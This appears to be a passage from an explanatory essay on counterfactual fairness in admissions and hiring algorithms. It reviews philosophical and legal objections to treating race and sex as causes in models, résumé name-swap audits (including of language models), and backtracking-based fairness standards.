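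A lottery can admit fewer students from a target group than another policy would, and also produce fewer graduates. Suppose a college has 100 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Strong applicants have a 90% chance of graduating and the rest have a 50% chance. Group 0 has 50 strong applicants and group 1, the target group, has 30. A lottery admits about 50 people from each group, and about 66 of the 100 students graduate. The college could instead admit 49 strong applicants from group 0, all 30 strong applicants from group 1 and 21 others from group 1. It would then have 51 students from the target group and about 82 graduates.

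The lottery result assumes that an applicant's record leaves their counterfactual score uncertain. If a change of race moved everyone's score by the same amount c, as in an additive-noise model, the college could use cutoffs that differ by c between groups and still be counterfactually fair. The general theorem does not cover that case when there is only one score, because it assumes that an applicant's score in one group does not determine their score in the other. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such exact relationships to be rare, since race probably affects scores in complicated ways. If they are right, a developer who uses an additive-noise model avoids the lottery only by ignoring uncertainty about the counterfactual score.

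*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) repeats the criticism and proposes a different causal standard, which compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with the rate if the college did not exist. This standard concerns the effects of admission rather than race, and many efficient policies can satisfy it.

Silva answers this kind of objection without naming Nilforoshan and colleagues. He writes that anyone who expects counterfactual fairness alone to produce Pareto optimality has "seriously misunderstood it". In his view, it should apply to predictions, such as a forecast of an applicant's first-year grades. A college can then allocate places by a separate rule that also serves other goals, such as a minimum intake from a particular background. He admits that the 2017 paper caused confusion by using "decision" and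 "prediction" interchangeably.

This avoids the lottery, but only because the final decisions no longer have to be counterfactually fair. An applicant could have a fair prediction and still lose a place because of her group. Nilforoshan and colleagues' result also covers only people who judge a policy by its graduates and its diversity. Someone who values equal treatment for its own sake, or who thinks graduation rates themselves reflect prejudice, might accept fewer graduates and less diversity.

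Silva also considers how counterfactual fairness can harm the people it is supposed to help. A counterfactually fair prediction can raise a disadvantaged applicant's score without changing the conditions she will face. If prejudice makes her business more likely to fail, a loan may leave her in debt, and she may lose years and money on a demanding degree. A bank or college could use these risks to justify rejecting her for her own good. Silva replies that institutions should share the risk instead, for example through public funds for borrowers, tax incentives for banks, or quick transfers to a more suitable course.

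## What does it mean to change a person's race or sex?

The disputes over parity and cost all assume that one can set A to another value in a model and work out what follows for the same person. Some legal scholars and philosophers doubt that this step makes sense when A is race or sex. Their objection concerns what race and sex are, so better data would not settle it.

An older doubt is whether race can be a cause at all, since nobody can change an applicant's race when she applies. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin summed up this doubt in the slogan "no causation without manipulation". By their standard, a drug can be a cause because a doctor can give it or withhold it. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this debate misses the main problem, which is what race would have to be for a model to change it and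 leave the rest of the person the same.

### Race and its signs

Her first premise, which comes from the logic of experiments, is that a treatment must change one thing about a person and leave them otherwise the same. Her second premise is the constructivist theory of race, which she says most academics and judges accept. In this theory, race consists of social relations and meanings rather than a biological trait. These relations and meanings formed over centuries of slavery, immigration law and segregation, as signs such as skin colour and names came to mark a person's social position.

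She therefore argues that two people of different races are never otherwise identical, because the signs of race affect what their other characteristics mean. If a researcher gives a Black and a white job applicant the same high school diploma, an employer may read the two diplomas differently, because schools in Black neighbourhoods have often been worse as a result of segregation and neglect. The researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly white school instead, but that has associations of its own.

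A defender of the causal model could say that race means only the signs, which a researcher can change. Kohler-Hausmann replies that this makes race like freckles. An employer who rejects people with freckles is irrational and unkind, but no society has organised itself around freckles, and no law singles them out. In her view, an act is discriminatory when it relies on or reproduces the social meaning of a category in a morally objectionable way.

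Kohler-Hausmann's title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy wears make-up to pass as white, and a shop gives him a free newspaper. She accepts that he would have had to pay as a Black man, but argues that we recognise this as discrimination only because we already know what being Black or white means in the United States.

The sketch shows that a true counterfactual is not enough to establish discrimination. She accepts the counterfactual as true, so the sketch doesn't show that it is meaningless. Kusner and colleagues could agree that deciding which attributes to protect requires a moral theory. Her stronger claim, about changing the whole person, depends on how much of a person's life counts as part of their race.

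### Effects of sex, or parts of it?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the objection to causal graphs. They distinguish causes from *constitutive* relations, which make a thing what it is. August does not cause summer in the Northern Hemisphere; it is part of summer. Likewise, they argue, going to Sunday Mass is neither a cause nor an effect of being Catholic, but part of what being Catholic means. Their argument about sex has four steps:

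1. Each arrow in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism, so a modeller can change one and leave the others as they are. This property is called *modularity*.
2. If a feature is part of what makes a social category what it is, changing the feature changes the category, and modularity fails.
3. Sex, as a category that people worry about in discrimination, consists partly of social patterns, such as which subjects and careers men and women choose.
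4. A graph with an arrow from sex to department, like the one for Berkeley, therefore mistakes a part of the category for one of its effects.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support the third step with an example. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is an odd personal dislike. But if society had long steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be discrimination. They conclude that having attached earlobes would then mean more than having ears of a certain shape.

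The example gives good reason to think that social patterns explain why a trait needs protection, but it is less clear that the patterns become part of the trait. One could instead say that earlobes are still just earlobes, and that people now face unjust treatment because of them.

The argument is also stronger when applied to societies than to individuals. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can easily imagine one Catholic who never goes to Mass, because that leaves Catholicism as it is. They object to questions such as how a university would treat women if men and women applied to mathematics at equal rates, since sex would have a different meaning in that world. Counterfactual fairness changes one applicant's sex and can leave society unchanged, but the modeller still has to decide which other facts about the applicant would change as a result.

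### Which facts about Nora stay the same?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." To judge whether it is true, we need to know what being Latina is. They consider three views of race. Sceptics think races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists keep the concept to fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that race in this sense cannot be varied for other purposes. The third view is that race is a set of inherited physical traits. A model could change these traits, but Kasirzadeh and Smart consider this view scientifically outdated. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on a theory of race that its users should reject.

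Their second argument is that "the same person" is vague. Would Nora have the same parents, first language and neighbourhood if she were not Latina? The sentence about her admission could be true or false depending on the answers.

The first argument is weakest in its brief treatment of constructivism. A constructivist could hold that race is social and still ask how a person's life would differ in another social position. Kasirzadeh and Smart also misdescribe the 2017 definition. They write that everything except race stays the same, but Kusner and colleagues let every descendant of A change, including exam scores. Kasirzadeh and Smart's version of the formula also has a′ where it should have a in the last condition, so it compares people in different groups. These mistakes don't undermine their second argument, because the latent variables are what make the counterfactual Nora the same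 person, and someone has to decide what those variables include.

The objection is also more serious for some kinds of constructivism than for others. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "thin" view from a "thick" one. On the thin view, society gives race its importance, but a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry, so schooling and exam scores can be effects of race. On the thick view, a person's race also depends on social facts, which may include housing, work and education. Critics of the thick view say it implies that people could change their race by moving house. Its defenders reply that such choices can have racial meaning without being enough to change anyone's race.

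### What an arrow assumes

Even a modeller who accepts race as a cause may not know which way an arrow between race and another variable should point. *The Social and Statistical Construction of Race* examines people with the same light brown skin tone in Freedman's Bank records from 1865 to 1874. The 1870 census was more likely to classify them as White or Mulatto if they were wealthier or could read. In modern data, the race that people with light brown skin report also varies with their income and whether they completed college.

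The direction of the causal arrow between race and a feature determines whether a predictor may use that feature. If race affects wealth, a level 1 predictor cannot use wealth. If wealth instead affects which race people are assigned, the predictor can use it, unless the modeller also protects the causes of race. If each affects the other, the modeller can avoid a loop by recording wealth at different dates, so that earlier wealth affects race and race affects later wealth. On the thick view, wealth may be part of race, in which case neither arrow is right.

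The graph also does not show which of its routes are fair. Path-specific fairness leaves that judgement to the user, and an example from Kohler-Hausmann shows what it involves. An employer dismisses a pregnant woman and says the reason is not her pregnancy but her need for physical accommodations at work. A modeller could draw this as

pregnancy → need for accommodations → dismissal

and call the route fair. But needing accommodations is part of what pregnancy involves for many women, and whether an employer should provide them is a moral question. Two people could agree on every number in the model and still disagree about whether the dismissal was discriminatory.

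### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Defenders of causal models have a strong answer to Holland and Rubin's slogan, which is that something can in principle be a cause even if we cannot change it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann attribute this argument to several researchers, including Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour, who wrote the 2014 commentary *Race and Sex Are Causes*. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* gives the example of tectonic plates, whose movement causes earthquakes although nobody can stop it. It also says that being born with two X chromosomes causes lower salaries, and that we can specify the alternative, being born with an X and a Y. Judea Pearl complains in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that the slogan became a dogma that discouraged researchers from calling sex or race a cause.

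*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* accepts that race and sex can be causes, but is more cautious about putting numbers on their effects. For example, the claim that a particular group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease if they had been Afro-Caribbean goes further than the claim that race affects health. Counterfactual fairness needs quantitative claims of this kind about individuals.

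In the chromosome example, a change of sex starts at conception, but a change of race has no obvious starting point. Mossé and colleagues mention a thought experiment in which someone alters the genes of a fetus and gives it to a mother of another race, but they say this is clearly not what courts and computer scientists have in mind. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that something can be a cause even if it can't be changed in practice. The defence therefore answers the slogan but not her objection.

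### One word for many changes

Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific interventions, such as changing the race that other people perceive. This makes the idea clearer, but the same predictor can be fair under one of these interventions and unfair under another.

Under X = 2A + U, the applicant from group 1 who scored 5 got two of those points from her group membership. Suppose one comes from teachers who favour students they see as members of group 1, and the other from her family's access to better schools. The school she is applying to predicts her grade from her score alone.

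| What changes | Her score | Would the prediction change? |
|---|---|---|
| The race on her application form | 5 | No |
| The race her teachers perceived | 4 | Yes |
| Her race from birth, including her access to schools | 3 | Yes |

The shorthand is harmless only if the equations describe the change the user has in mind. As Fawkes and colleagues argued, the law school equations do not describe a change at the moment of application, and they can describe a change from birth only if race and the latent variables are independent. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the appeal to perceived race for another reason. They say that people disagree about what race is, so a modeller who refers to perceived race still has to explain what people are perceiving.

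### Race as a bundle

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, try to make the separate changes precise. They treat race as a collection of elements, such as skin tone, neighbourhood and dialect, and say researchers can study some of these as causes. One kind of study shows people a racial cue, such as a name, and measures their response. Another compares members of the same group who differ in one element.

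The lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) list three difficulties with treating race as a single cause: nobody can manipulate it, almost everything about a person comes after it, and racial categories are unstable. Wasow and Sen call treating race as a bundle of elements a "partial solution" to the first two. An element such as a name can change during a person's life, so a researcher can separate what came before the change from what came after.

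Kohler-Hausmann objects that the elements may not keep their effects when a researcher separates them. A name signals race only because of its place in a wider system of meanings. The effect of one element can also depend on another. Suppose a lender turns down applicants only when both their name and their neighbourhood suggest that they are Black. For an applicant with neither sign, changing only the name or only the neighbourhood would have no effect, but changing both would lead to a rejection. Two studies of such applicants that each changed one sign would therefore find no effect.

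The approach can still be useful, since researchers can study combinations of elements. But a predictor that is fair with respect to names or dialect is not necessarily fair with respect to race, and a developer who protects only the elements that are easy to change may leave out the most important ones.

### Modelling race at two levels

Mossé and colleagues accept that race may consist of social facts and still want to treat it as a cause. They trace the conflict to an assumption both sides share, that race and its parts must appear in the same graph. They instead put them in separate models. For example, a bird might peck at anything red. In a detailed model, it pecks because an object is crimson or scarlet, and in a simpler model, it pecks because the object is red. An object can't be changed from red to blue without changing its exact shade, but its redness is still a cause of the pecking.

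One account describes race using two models, one detailed and one simpler. The detailed model contains facts such as appearance, ancestry, schooling and housing, and a rule called an *alignment* assigns a race to each combination of these facts. On this account, changing someone's race means changing these facts until the rule assigns a different race. Many combinations would do this, just as an object can become blue by turning cyan or turquoise. The simpler model works well if all of these changes have nearly the same effect on the outcome, a condition called *causal consistency*.

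The main advantage is that the modeller has to write the rule down. Someone with a thin view of race can leave housing out of it, someone with a thick view can include housing, and they can argue about the difference. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also want researchers to state what makes up a category, but they propose separate constitutive diagrams for this.

The two-level model is a reply to the claim that race can never appear in a causal model, but it does less to support a particular estimate of someone's counterfactual exam score. Consistency is plausible for a bird that ignores shades of red, but much less so for exam scores, because changing an applicant's appearance would probably affect her score differently from changing her school. If so, "her score if she had been white" has no single value, even if the modeller states every assumption.

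### What a change of name tests

A 2004 experiment on race by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, which Mossé and colleagues analyse, avoids many of these problems. Employers received made-up résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Better qualifications also increased callbacks more for résumés with white-sounding names.

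In a résumé experiment, the employer is the subject, and the treatment is a sign of the applicant's race, such as a name. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed this approach as a general solution for research on discrimination. The treatment happens at a definite time, and everything else on the résumé is settled before then. Kohler-Hausmann points out that the approach also excludes any effect race had before the employer read the résumé. If segregation sent an applicant to a worse school, that school is listed under both names.

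A name test therefore compares f(x, a) with f(x, a′), where f is the decision rule and x is the real record. Counterfactual fairness compares f(x, a) with f(x_{A←a′}, a′), so the record changes too. The table shows both comparisons for the applicant who scored 5, assuming the school learns her group from her name.

| Predictor | Real prediction | After a name change | If her group had been different |
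|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| X − 2A | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The first predictor passes the name test even though it is counterfactually unfair. The second uses her group to correct her score, which makes it counterfactually fair but also makes it fail the name test. An auditor who relied on the name test would therefore reject the predictor that Kusner and colleagues recommend.

Researchers also disagree about whether a name test measures the effect of race or only the effect of a sign. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) report that most of the causal literature defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race and often equates this with "disparate treatment", a legal term for treating someone worse because of their group. In the framework of Mossé and colleagues, the test measures the effect of race if changing the name has the same effect on callbacks as changing race itself:

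P(callback | do(race 1)) − P(callback | do(race 2)) = P(callback | do(résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(résumé 2)).

This is plausible if the employer knows nothing about the applicant beyond the résumé and the name is a clear sign of race, but some names are not. In Wasow and Sen's slides, about 90% of people called Washington are Black, compared with only 75% of people called Jefferson. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* therefore recommends measuring how people perceive race as well as how they decide. Suppose employers are 10 percentage points less likely to call back an applicant they perceive as Black. If only 75% of employers perceive the applicant as Black from one name, and none do from the comparison name, the measured gap will be 7.5 points.

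Auditors can use the same design on a language model that screens job applicants. They can restart the model and give it the same résumé under each name, whereas an employer who has already read the résumé cannot judge it afresh. But this changes only the name. If the résumé lists a historically Black university, a white-sounding name gives the model mixed signals. If it lists a low exam score that resulted from a worse school, a model that ignores names will pass the audit and still count the score against the applicant.

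This is strong evidence on the narrower question of whether the name itself affects the decision. A large gap shows that it does, and researchers don't have to assume anything about how race shaped the applicant's life. If they find no gap, they still don't know whether the record reflects earlier discrimination. The design also cannot test every kind of decision. Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of police commanders deciding where to send patrols. They already know the racial make-up of each neighbourhood, so a researcher cannot change what they perceive.

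### Keeping race fixed and changing the circumstances

Joshua Loftus, one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, later worked with Lucius Bynum and Julia Stoyanovich on a standard that keeps protected attributes such as race and sex fixed. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, they ask what would have to be different about a person's circumstances for that person to get a different decision.

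It relies on *backtracking* counterfactuals, for which *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) gave the first formal account in probabilistic causal models. Unlike an intervention, backtracking keeps all the equations and changes the latent variables. The applicant with A = 1 and X = 5 has U = 3 under X = 2A + U. If she had scored 3 as a member of group 1, her U would have been 1.

Usually several changes could explain a different result, so the user has to say which latent variables a person could change. The user also chooses an *opportunity set*, S, of changeable features that matter for the decision. One version of the standard requires, for every possible decision y\*,

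P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a) = P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*).

The asterisks mark counterfactual values. The left side describes the opportunities that would go with decision y\* for this person, and the right side describes them for the whole population.

Suppose a company offers jobs to everyone in the majority group, but only to qualified applicants from the minority. The groups are the same size, and half of each is qualified. A minority applicant is qualified in all the circumstances in which she would get an offer, while a majority applicant is qualified in only half of his. Among all applicants who get offers, two thirds are qualified. Both applicants' figures differ from this, so the company violates the standard for both, and we can show this without imagining either applicant in the other group.

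The paper also tested the standard on 5,000 law students. When the opportunity set included the LSAT score, no predictor met the standard, not even one that made random predictions, which the 2017 definition allows. Random predictions fail because the new standard also counts unequal opportunities that existed before anyone made a prediction. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* concludes that fairness in such cases requires changing the process that produced the inequality. This may be true, but a test that no predictor can pass gives little help to a developer who has to choose one. Leaving the LSAT score out of the opportunity set makes the test easier to pass, and whether to do so is again a moral judgement.

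Backtracking still needs a causal model and latent variables, so the earlier doubts about untestable equations also apply to it. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* presents the method as a complement to interventions and notes that it cannot reveal causal structure.

Keeping race fixed does not fully avoid the constitutive objection either. On the thick view, changing an applicant's schooling and housing may change parts of her race. Kohler-Hausmann raises a similar problem for a proposal by Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson to measure the health gap that would remain if Black and white Americans had the same distribution of income and social status. She asks why race would still affect health in the same way in such a different society. The problem is smaller when a model changes only one applicant's circumstances, because society can stay as it is.
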